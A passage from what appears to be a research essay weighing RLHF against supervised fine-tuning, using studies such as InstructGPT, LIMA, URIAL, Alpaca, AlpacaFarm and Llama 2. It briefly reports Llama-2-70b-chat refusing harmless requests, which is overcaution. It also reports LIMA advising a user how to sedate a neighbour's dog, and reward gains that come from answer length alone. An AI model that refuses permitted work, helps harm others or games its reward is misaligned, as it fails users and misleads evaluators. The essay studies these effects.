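Forum users later argued over whether OpenAI had lied. One called it "a pretty definitive case of lying" and challenged others to name anyone who had understood the situation correctly before the index came out. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said the models were the same, though readers had to study the documentation very carefully to notice. The second user agreed that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear up the confusion, but said some of its researchers had tried. Because of the footnote, it is hard to show that OpenAI lied outright,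 but the announcement was misleading, and OpenAI left the false impression uncorrected for months. Claims from 2022 about what RLHF did to text-davinci-002 therefore need checking.

### Tests with known answers

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of the pair. They tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets of language-understanding tasks, such as classifying film reviews and finding names in a text. They wrote three prompts for each dataset and tried them with zero, one and three worked examples. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the datasets.

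| Test | 002, no examples | 003, no examples | 002, three examples | 003, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 47.4 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 63.0 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| PKU-SEGPOS (parts of speech in Chinese) | 39.1 | 65.9 | 51.8 | 76.9 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage, exact match) | 65.3 | 43.4 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
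| MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) | 72.7 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.0 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 85.7 |

On SNLI, text-davinci-003 led the older model by 20 points without examples, but had no lead with three. The older model could evidently do the task but often needed examples. The pattern on QQP was nearly the same. On the Chinese test, however, the newer model's lead stayed at about 25 points even with examples, so examples can't replace everything that changed between the two models.

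The newer model probably scored lower on SQuAD because its answers were longer. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it has the same words as the stored one, so a full sentence containing the right name scores zero, even though a person asking about the passage might have preferred it. Without examples, the newer model trailed by 22 points on exact match, but by only 11 on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. With three examples of short answers, it scored slightly higher than the older model on both measures.

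The newer model was also less sensitive to how a prompt was worded on some tests. On QQP without examples, its scores varied by about 0.7 points around the average, compared with 5.7 for text-davinci-002. This matters for usefulness because most people type a question only once. On SQuAD, however, both models' scores varied by about 15 points.

Ye and colleagues concluded that text-davinci-003 was comparable to text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse at classifying sentiment and matching meanings. They suggested that RLHF makes responses more human-like without directly improving performance, though none of their 21 datasets measures how human-like a response is. Their summary understates the newer model's gains. In their overall results without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored higher on 14 of the 21 datasets, including one where text-davinci-002 gave too few usable answers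 to get a score. On the other 20, it gained more than 10 points on seven and lost more than 10 only on SQuAD 1.1.

Some of the newer model's gains disappeared when the researchers altered the test items. After they added a sentence to the SNLI items, text-davinci-003's score without examples in the prompt fell from 67.2% to 34.1%, and text-davinci-002's fell from 47.4% to 35.5%. Random guessing would get about 33%. Small gaps between the models elsewhere may be due to chance, because the researchers tested text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 items per dataset and text-davinci-003 on the full datasets.

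*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) also evaluated both models, but it is poorly suited to measuring what RLHF contributed. Its prompts normally include five solved examples, which removes much of the advantage that text-davinci-003 had on tests like SNLI. A correct answer can lose credit for being in the wrong format. The benchmark ranks models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model outscores, averaged over the tests, so a one-point lead counts as much as a thirty-point lead. Liang and colleagues warn that the benchmark doesn't test open-ended instructions, where a preference-trained model should do best.

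### Open-ended answers

When OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, it said the model was better at writing, following complex instructions and producing long texts, but made no claim about accuracy. Scale AI compared the model with text-davinci-002 on both writing and accuracy, and its accuracy results resemble those of Ye and colleagues. With four labeled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 classified 87.2% of 250 Yelp reviews correctly and text-davinci-002 classified 91.6%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model scored "more than 30% higher" than the older one, and about as well as the older one did with examples.

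In writing, text-davinci-003 improved most clearly at following rules about form. Asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-002 soon stopped rhyming, while text-davinci-003 rhymed nearly all the way through. Its line "The atmosphere is really bold" seems to be there only to rhyme with "cold". When asked for iambic pentameter, text-davinci-003 also came closer to it, while the older model wrote a poem that did not follow the meter. Scale AI chose these examples and gave no success rate for either model.

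In its one preference test, workers judged explanations of how the models had classified Yelp reviews. They preferred text-davinci-003's explanation in about 75% of 100 cases. InstructGPT had a similar win rate against its SFT baseline, 73.4%, but the similarity means little. With 100 cases, the margin of error is nearly 9 percentage points either way. The prompts also differed, because text-davinci-002 had a worked example and text-davinci-003 didn't. And the test covered only explanations of review ratings, which are a small part of what people ask a chatbot for.

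The judges weren't neutral either, because they came from the workforce of Scale AI, which had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for text-davinci-003. If they had similar tastes or instructions to the workers who gave that feedback, the newer model had an advantage like the one InstructGPT had with OpenAI's contractors.

Length may also account for part of the preference. Text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more than text-davinci-002 when summarizing 60 Wikipedia introductions. When the prompt asked for one sentence, the newer model averaged 42 words and the older one 23, and the newer model's shortest summary had 32 words. Scale AI found the extra material usually worth having but recommended the older model to customers who wanted brevity, so RLHF may have made the product worse for them.

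### What else may have changed

OpenAI stated in its model index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time of training, so two models with the same training method might have learned from different data. OpenAI had several months between the two releases to collect new demonstrations and customers' prompts. If it used them for text-davinci-003, some of the improvement came from better data, and another round of FeedME on that data might have produced part of the same improvement.

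The base models may also have differed. Both belong to the GPT-3.5 series, but OpenAI didn't publish enough to show that their pretraining was identical. The company could have continued pretraining on newer text or added a technique it never mentioned. There is no direct evidence that it did either, but a 25-point gain on a Chinese part-of-speech benchmark is a reason to take the possibility seriously. Training on human preferences about English answers seems unlikely to have produced that gain.

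These changes would make RLHF look more effective than it was, while any answers from RLHF models in the FeedME collection would have the opposite effect.

It also matters which model PPO started from, and OpenAI didn't say. If it started from text-davinci-002, the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to a FeedME model. If it started from a model trained only on demonstrations, the comparison is between two ways of using human ratings. The second case would be better evidence on whether OpenAI could have done without RLHF, because OpenAI already had FeedME in production as a substitute.

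The newer model needed fewer examples and followed formal constraints better. RLHF probably caused much of this improvement, because a reward model can penalize an answer that ignores the request. There is too little evidence to quantify RLHF's contribution to open-ended answers.

### Why ChatGPT's better conversation doesn't settle it

Not everyone who used these models for work noticed a large improvement from RLHF. One developer who had used OpenAI's API most days for about a year reported that quality improved greatly from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but much less clearly from there to text-davinci-003. This is one person's impression, and the first step included a new base model. But it fits the test results, since an experienced developer can write prompts with examples and would gain least from a model that doesn't need them.

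Many people first used these models through ChatGPT, which seemed far better at conversation than anything they had used before. They weren't comparing it with text-davinci-002 under equal conditions. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on whole conversations written by people, and that supervised fine-tuning alone would teach a model to answer follow-up questions. ChatGPT also included earlier messages in each prompt automatically, while API customers had to add them themselves.

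Training for chat can substantially change a model's answers even when RLHF is already present. Ye and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a later model that they describe as a version of text-davinci-003 that OpenAI optimized for chat. Its exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 with no examples in the prompt was 26.7, compared with 43.4 for text-davinci-003, and on an English part-of-speech test it failed to produce answers in the required format. The researchers attributed the low SQuAD score largely to the fact that it often answered in complete sentences. They also suspected that it was a smaller model, so chat training may not explain the whole difference.

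Isolating the effect of RLHF would require training text-davinci-002 to imitate the same conversations as ChatGPT, offering it in the same free chat window, and letting people use both models without knowing which was which. Only OpenAI had the model and the conversations to do that.

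## How far does supervised fine-tuning get on its own?

In 2023, several research groups reported that models trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could match or beat text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. One of these models was fine-tuned on just 1,000 examples. These results are only weak evidence that OpenAI could have skipped RLHF, because some of the models were trained to imitate the answers of RLHF models, and the people who judged them were often more impressed by style than by accuracy.

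### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, GPT-3 fails on the moon-landing prompt only because it continues the prompt as the wrong kind of web page, and a small number of good examples should fix that.

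Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They called the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment".

| Source of the answers | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer forums) | 400 | about 527 | top-voted answer, with a score of at least 10 |
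| wikiHow (how-to articles) | 200 | 1,811 | random articles from a moderated site |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | written for the purpose |
| Reddit (short fiction and poems) | 150 | 274 | picked by hand from the most upvoted posts |
| An academic instruction dataset | 50 | 92 | one example per task, lightly edited |

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

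These percentages count ties as wins for LIMA. Text-davinci-003 won the other 35% outright, and Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA won more often than it lost. If a tie counts as half a win, LIMA's win rate was between 50% and 65%, a lead of at most 108 Elo points. By the same calculation, LIMA was between 49 and 225 points behind GPT-4.

LIMA's lead over text-davinci-003 doesn't show that SFT is better than RLHF, because the two were built on different base models. LIMA's training examples were also much longer on average than InstructGPT's demonstrations, so it probably wrote fuller answers, which raters tend to prefer. The test prompts also favored LIMA, since 230 of the 300 came from colleagues of the people who wrote its training examples. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the two groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

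LIMA is still good evidence that SFT alone can produce a usable assistant. Of the 50 answers the researchers examined, 44 met the requirements of the prompt and 25 were excellent. The model could also hold a conversation to some extent, although its training data contained none, and it failed on 15 of 42 replies. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and retrained it, it failed on one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The test covered only ten conversations, but it suggests that ChatGPT could have learned to handle follow-up questions from its demonstrations.

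LIMA was less dependable with harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it. Only 13 training examples dealt with such requests, so more might have helped. Zhou and colleagues also warned that unlucky sampling could produce a weak answer, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

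### How little changes between a base model and an assistant

If tuning mostly selects a format, a tuned model should choose the same words as its base model most of the time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this on Llama-2-7b and its chat version, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF. At each position in the chat model's answers to 1,000 prompts, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token.

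The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. Many of the tokens it ranked lower were words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which structure an answer or begin a refusal. Most words that carried facts were the same in both models. The models differed more near the start of an answer than later. Lin and colleagues found a similarly small share of changed tokens in two models trained by SFT alone, so this measure doesn't show that RLHF changed anything SFT didn't.

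The agreement is high partly because the base model always continued from text that the chat model had written. In the moon-landing example, the important choice comes at the first word. Once an answer begins "People went to the", a base model hardly needs training to continue with "moon". Changing a few tokens can therefore turn a list of homework questions into an answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a similar point about chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which 5% of moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

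Lin and colleagues also tried to make base models behave like assistants without further training. Their method, URIAL, adds a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing general instructions and three example answers, before the user's question. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them on safety.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six scores |
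|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (RLHF) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (RLHF) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The smaller chat model's lead over URIAL comes almost entirely from its safety score. Without that score, the two averages differ by less than 0.02 points. The larger chat model scored below URIAL on helpfulness and sometimes refused harmless requests, such as one for a twist in a murder mystery.

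These scores depend heavily on style. Llama-2-7b scored more than a point higher with URIAL than with plain examples, and its answers were more than twice as long. Lin and colleagues cautioned that training may still be necessary for coding and mathematics, where their prompted models were weak. But for ordinary requests, a good prompt on a strong base model got close to the results of Meta's full post-training. OpenAI could have used a hidden prompt like this in ChatGPT.

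Hewitt and colleagues showed that a base model can start following instructions even when its fine-tuning data contains none. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the answers from LIMA's data. This model won 43.3% of comparisons with one trained on both instructions and answers, while the base model won only 2.4%. This was possible because the base model could already match instructions to answers. About 80% of the time, it assigned a higher probability to an instruction's own answer than to the answer to a different instruction. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figure was 77%.

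Training on a single unrelated task also worked, though less well. A model fine-tuned only to write poems from their titles won 22.9% of comparisons, and one fine-tuned only to solve school math problems won 23.7%. Both could respond sensibly to general requests. Training on chess games didn't help, because the model answered nearly every request with a chess game.

Hewitt and colleagues even got a win rate of 24.4% without changing the model's parameters. They wrote three rules that adjusted the base model's token probabilities as it generated text. One steadily raised the probability of ending the response, one discouraged repetition, and one changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. By the Elo formula, this closed about 450 points of the 644-point gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned one.

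Getting a base model to attempt an answer is therefore easy, at least with base models from 2023 and 2024. Pretraining data increasingly includes examples of instructions and answers, which would make it easier. Hewitt and colleagues got similar results with OLMo, whose developers hadn't deliberately included such data, but neither experiment used GPT-3. The model adjusted by the rules also still lost three-quarters of its comparisons with a model trained on about 1,000 examples.

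### Alpaca, Vicuna and the false promise of imitation

Two months before LIMA, a group at Stanford had apparently matched text-davinci-003 with a much smaller model. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples, which text-davinci-003 generated from 175 instructions and answers written by people. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison on requests such as writing emails and social media posts, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

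One person who shared a link to *Alpaca* on a forum took this result as support for a suspicion that RLHF improves performance but "is not essential". However, the judges were five of the students who had built the model, and with only 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary and reported that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma.

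The developers of Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked claims of this kind in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained their own imitators of ChatGPT, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

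Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation had made the models less accurate on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The table gives their scores out of 100, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After imitating ChatGPT's conversations | After imitating ChatGPT's short factual answers |
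|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Format may explain part of the decline. The test was scored by exact match, which penalizes a model that has learned from conversations to answer in whole sentences. A model trained on the short factual answers in the last column learned a format that suited the test. But training on conversations didn't improve scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU or on a coding test either, and using more conversations didn't help.

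More conversations did make the models sound more like ChatGPT. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. With the most training data, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% agreement between two answers from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitator gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

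Using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores, so Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should concentrate on better base models. Ouyang and colleagues had given nearly the opposite advice after InstructGPT, recommending improving existing models over training larger ones. The two groups were dealing with different problems. GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task, which post-training could fix, while the imitation models attempted it confidently and got it wrong.

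"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" weakens the claim that Alpaca and Vicuna matched OpenAI's models. But it doesn't show that they fell short because they lacked RLHF, since ChatGPT also had a much stronger base model. Gudibande and colleagues thought a company with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's manner and behavior by fine-tuning on its answers.

### Inheriting RLHF from another model

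Even if Alpaca had matched text-davinci-003 on every test, it wouldn't have shown that OpenAI could do without RLHF. SFT on another model's answers adjusts the new model to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[log π_student(y|x)]

The average is over prompts x and answers y written by the teacher, which for Alpaca is text-davinci-003. π_student(y|x) is the probability that the new model, the student, assigns to the teacher's answer. The quantity is largest when the student gives every possible answer the same probability as the teacher. With enough examples and a capable enough student, SFT would reproduce everything that PPO had taught text-davinci-003. A comparison would then find no difference between student and teacher, although the teacher couldn't have existed without RLHF.

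Gudibande and colleagues observed this kind of transfer in models they trained to imitate ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic language and decline questionable requests. The imitators became less toxic as they trained on more of its answers, and learned to refuse in a similar way.

The studies differ in how much they could have inherited.

| Model | Source of the example answers | Possible influence of RLHF or human ratings |
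|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | direct imitation of an RLHF model |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT | direct imitation of an RLHF model |
| URIAL | three examples edited by researchers | format modeled on ChatGPT, general instructions adapted from Llama-2-chat |
| LIMA | forum users, wikiHow and researchers | upvotes, and the researchers' idea of a good assistant |
| Hewitt and colleagues' poetry and math models | poets and writers of math problems | almost none |

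URIAL involves no training, but its prompt copies the way ChatGPT restates the question, lists numbered points and ends with a summary. Lin and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT's lists came from its reward model, because people giving feedback had liked them. If so, URIAL's prompt uses a format that OpenAI's raters had already shown people prefer.

LIMA mostly avoids this problem because people, not an RLHF model, wrote its training answers. But 550 of the 1,000 examples came from forums where users vote. For the 400 from Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took only the top-voted answer to each question. OpenAI's FeedME method similarly keeps only top-rated answers, but its raters scored mostly model-written ones. LIMA therefore did not use RLHF in the narrow sense, but it did use human judgments about which answers are better.

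Zhou and colleagues tested the value of choosing answers carefully by training 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, either filtered or unfiltered. On a scale of 1 to 6, ChatGPT scored the model trained on filtered examples about half a point higher. Besides selecting answers by votes, the filter removed those that were too short, too long or written in the first person, so the experiment doesn't show how much the votes contributed.

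ChatGPT may also have had a subtler influence on the answers that Zhou and colleagues wrote and selected. They were aiming for the style of a helpful AI assistant in early 2023, when ChatGPT was the best-known example. OpenAI's contractors had no such model to imitate when they wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations. A team in 2021 might have needed several rounds of human feedback to discover what Zhou and colleagues could take for granted, although it could also have copied good forum answers without knowing anything about RLHF.

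### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the debate has been confused because nobody defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format" precisely. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a job. Most other tests have examined particular claims within the hypothesis.

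The claim that a few examples are enough to teach format has held up well. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned several open models on increasing amounts of data and classified their mistakes. On math problems and multi-step questions, 100 examples removed most formatting errors. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) found that models tuned on academic tasks did about as well with instructions that only described the possible outputs as with full instructions. This suggests that much of what multitask instruction tuning teaches is also format.

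There is less support for the claim that tuning teaches only format. In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, reasoning errors continued to fall long after formatting errors had leveled off. Accuracy grew roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held up to the few thousand examples in most of their datasets. All three researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if people believe that more of it helps.

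They also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on about 1,000 examples from LIMA's data and the other on about 1,000 math problems with worked solutions. On a test of school math problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the math version got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the math version's only 0.24% of the time. If Zhou and colleagues had tested math by preference alone, LIMA might have looked excellent at it.

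The improvement in math could mean that training created a new ability or that it made an existing one more reliable. Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same ambiguity. Style is also hard to separate from reasoning, because writing out the steps is both a format and a way for a language model to work out the answer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a case where tuning mainly changed the style of an answer, so that the model broke an arithmetic problem into parts, which led it to the right result.

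Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but fine-tuning can add some. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and 65% after they fine-tuned it on the events. When they first trained the model on multistep questions about older facts, the same fine-tuning brought it to 81%. But a general assistant needs far more facts than anyone could put into 1,000 examples, or into OpenAI's 13,000.

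These tests don't show whether SFT or preference training is better at teaching format, because the hypothesis treats all post-training alike. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separated the two stages, but they studied the opinions models express, not how useful the answers are. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They repeated this at many points during SFT and then during preference training with PPO, DPO and a variant called SimPO.

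SFT changed the models' opinions quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca's data instead, it became more supportive of immigration. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed these opinions much less, and the researchers concluded that SFT largely determines the values a model expresses.

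Bhatia and colleagues' figures include some exceptions. On climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27. Neither increase is negligible compared with the changes from SFT. When the researchers created preference data in which the better and worse answers took opposite sides, DPO shifted opinions strongly. PPO still had almost no effect, probably because of the penalty for departing from the SFT model. PPO shifted opinions more when that penalty was weaker. OpenAI also used such a penalty for InstructGPT.

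The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and Alpaca's from text-davinci-003, so the opinions that models appeared to learn from SFT may have come partly from OpenAI's preference training. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutral answers to GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides.

The small effect of preference training on opinions is also weak evidence about its effect on usefulness. In the two popular datasets, the better and worse answers mostly expressed similar opinions and differed in length, tone and writing style. Preference training was therefore more likely to change how the models wrote than their opinions on immigration, and how a chatbot writes strongly affects people's ratings of it.

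## How much does preference training add when the rest is held fixed?

Preference training can make people like a model's answers much more while leaving its opinions mostly unchanged. To measure the effect, researchers apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to a base model and compare the result with a copy that also gets preference training. Judges usually prefer the copy, but the size of its lead varies a great deal, and part of the lead comes from longer answers. In the most detailed of the early experiments, SFT supplied most of the improvement over the base model.

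### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind more than a year before InstructGPT. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). The SFT models learned to imitate the posters' own summaries. The researchers then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model and trained with PPO. In the final test, paid labelers compared each model's summary with the poster's own.

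In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", evaluators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries from an SFT model ten times as large only 43% of the time, which puts the larger model about 127 Elo points behind. This comparison is fairer than InstructGPT's headline comparison with GPT-3 because both models had learned the task from examples.

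But the examples, which were the posters' own summaries, weren't very good. Labelers gave only 23% of them the top score of 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model got that score 20% of the time, so it had come close to the standard it was imitating, while the RLHF model of the same size got it 45% of the time. Better examples might have closed much of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues would have liked to put the same effort into high-quality demonstrations and compare the results, but collecting the preference data had already taken thousands of hours of labeling, and they left that experiment to others.

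Differences in summary length explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models, even though the researchers had kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. The RLHF model also did better on unfamiliar material. Without any training on news, it summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned for that task.

### Anthropic's models without demonstrations

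Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, started from a prompt instead of demonstrations. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote 14 conversations with a polite and accurate assistant and put them in front of each user's request. They then trained copies of the models to behave as if the prompt were there, a technique they called context distillation. The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

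D_KL(p_0(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p_0 is the original model and p_θ is the copy. D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the copy predicts text without the prompt exactly as the original does with it. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled copy only about 53% of the time, so the copy did almost as well.

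In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF directly to the distilled models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the RLHF models, and the gain from RLHF was roughly similar across sizes. On academic tests, RLHF made the small models worse. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same as before when it did.

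This experiment shows that preference training can turn a prompted base model into a much better assistant without contractors writing any demonstrations. It doesn't show what RLHF adds after SFT, because there was no SFT model to compare against. The gain is probably larger than it would have been for InstructGPT, since the model here also had to learn from RLHF some of what it would otherwise have learned from demonstrations.

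Bai and colleagues also varied the comparisons. They trained one 52-billion-parameter model on about 44,000 comparisons between answers by the distilled model. They trained another on the same number, but two-thirds of those comparisons involved answers from improved models, including some already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Comparisons are evidently more useful when the answers are about as good as those the model is learning to write, which supports OpenAI's decision to repeat the cycle of ranking and training for ChatGPT.

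### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of using preferences to train one small model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples, had 16 crowdworkers choose between pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, and trained on those choices. The crowdworkers then judged the finished models against text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

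| Model | How it was made | Win rate | Elo compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | no post-training | 6.5% | −423 |
| FeedME, simplified | more SFT, on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% | −46 |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | about five times as many examples | 40.7% | −26 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | the starting point for the preference methods | 44.3% | 0 |
| Expert iteration | SFT on answers the reward model scored highest | 45.7% | +10 |
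| Best-of-1024 | write 1,024 answers, show the highest-scoring one | 50.7% | +45 |
| PPO | reinforcement learning against the reward model | 55.1% | +75 |

SFT accounted for 423 of the 499 Elo points between the base model and the PPO model, or about 85%. That share overstates SFT's contribution because Alpaca's examples came from text-davinci-003, so some of the gain came from OpenAI's earlier preference training.

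The result for 52,000 examples is more favorable to preference training. Adding 42,000 examples to the SFT data brought no improvement, while adding 10,000 comparisons, at a cost of about $3,000, raised the win rate by nearly 11 points. This is one of the few experiments that compares preference data with more demonstrations. But the additional examples came from the same source as the first 10,000, so a set of better answers might still have helped.

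Dubois and colleagues trained a model with a simplified version of FeedME, and it did worse than the model they started from. Their version kept the better answer in every pair, even when both were poor, whereas OpenAI kept only top-rated answers. OpenAI sold two models trained with FeedME, so the method very likely has some value.

The PPO model's answers were also much longer. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in one short sentence, while the PPO model wrote a sentence or two about each. The average answer grew from 278 characters to 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but presumably means characters, since the models couldn't write more than 300 tokens.) The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and rated this small model slightly above ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.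 In a similar test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons and the PPO model 44%. The 75-point gain is reasonable evidence that these judges preferred the PPO model's answers, but much weaker evidence of how useful the answers were.

### Llama 2's successive rounds

*Llama 2* (2023) describes preference training on a budget closer to OpenAI's. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations, partly because, in a check of 180 examples, the SFT model's answers were often as good as those annotators had written by hand. It then put more of its annotation effort into comparisons and eventually gathered more than 1.4 million. Meta didn't report what the same money would have achieved with more skilled writers.

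Meta then trained five successive versions of its 70-billion-parameter chat model with fresh comparisons. The first four used rejection sampling (SFT on the model's own highest-scoring answers), and only the fifth added PPO. Based on scores from Meta's own reward models, the chat model overtook ChatGPT after the third version, before Meta had used PPO.

Those reward models' scores are unreliable for a model trained to raise them, so Meta also used GPT-4 to compare answers, and it preferred the final version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters gave Llama 2 a smaller lead. On about 4,000 prompts, they chose its answer 36% of the time, called 31.5% of the comparisons a tie and chose ChatGPT's answer for the rest. Counting a tie as half a win gives Llama 2 a 52% win rate, or a lead of 12 Elo points. The prompts included no coding or reasoning.

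A model can get worse at some tasks even as its scores rise from round to round. The third version was worse at writing rhyming verse than earlier versions. Meta had trained it only on answers from the second version, and the problem went away after Meta brought back good answers from earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports the progress from SFT through the five versions only on charts, so it supports the claim that preference training helped but doesn't give an exact gain over SFT.

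### Longer and less varied answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer responses. They trained models with PPO on three preference datasets and found that much of the increase in reward came from writing more. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over SFT, as judged by a language model.

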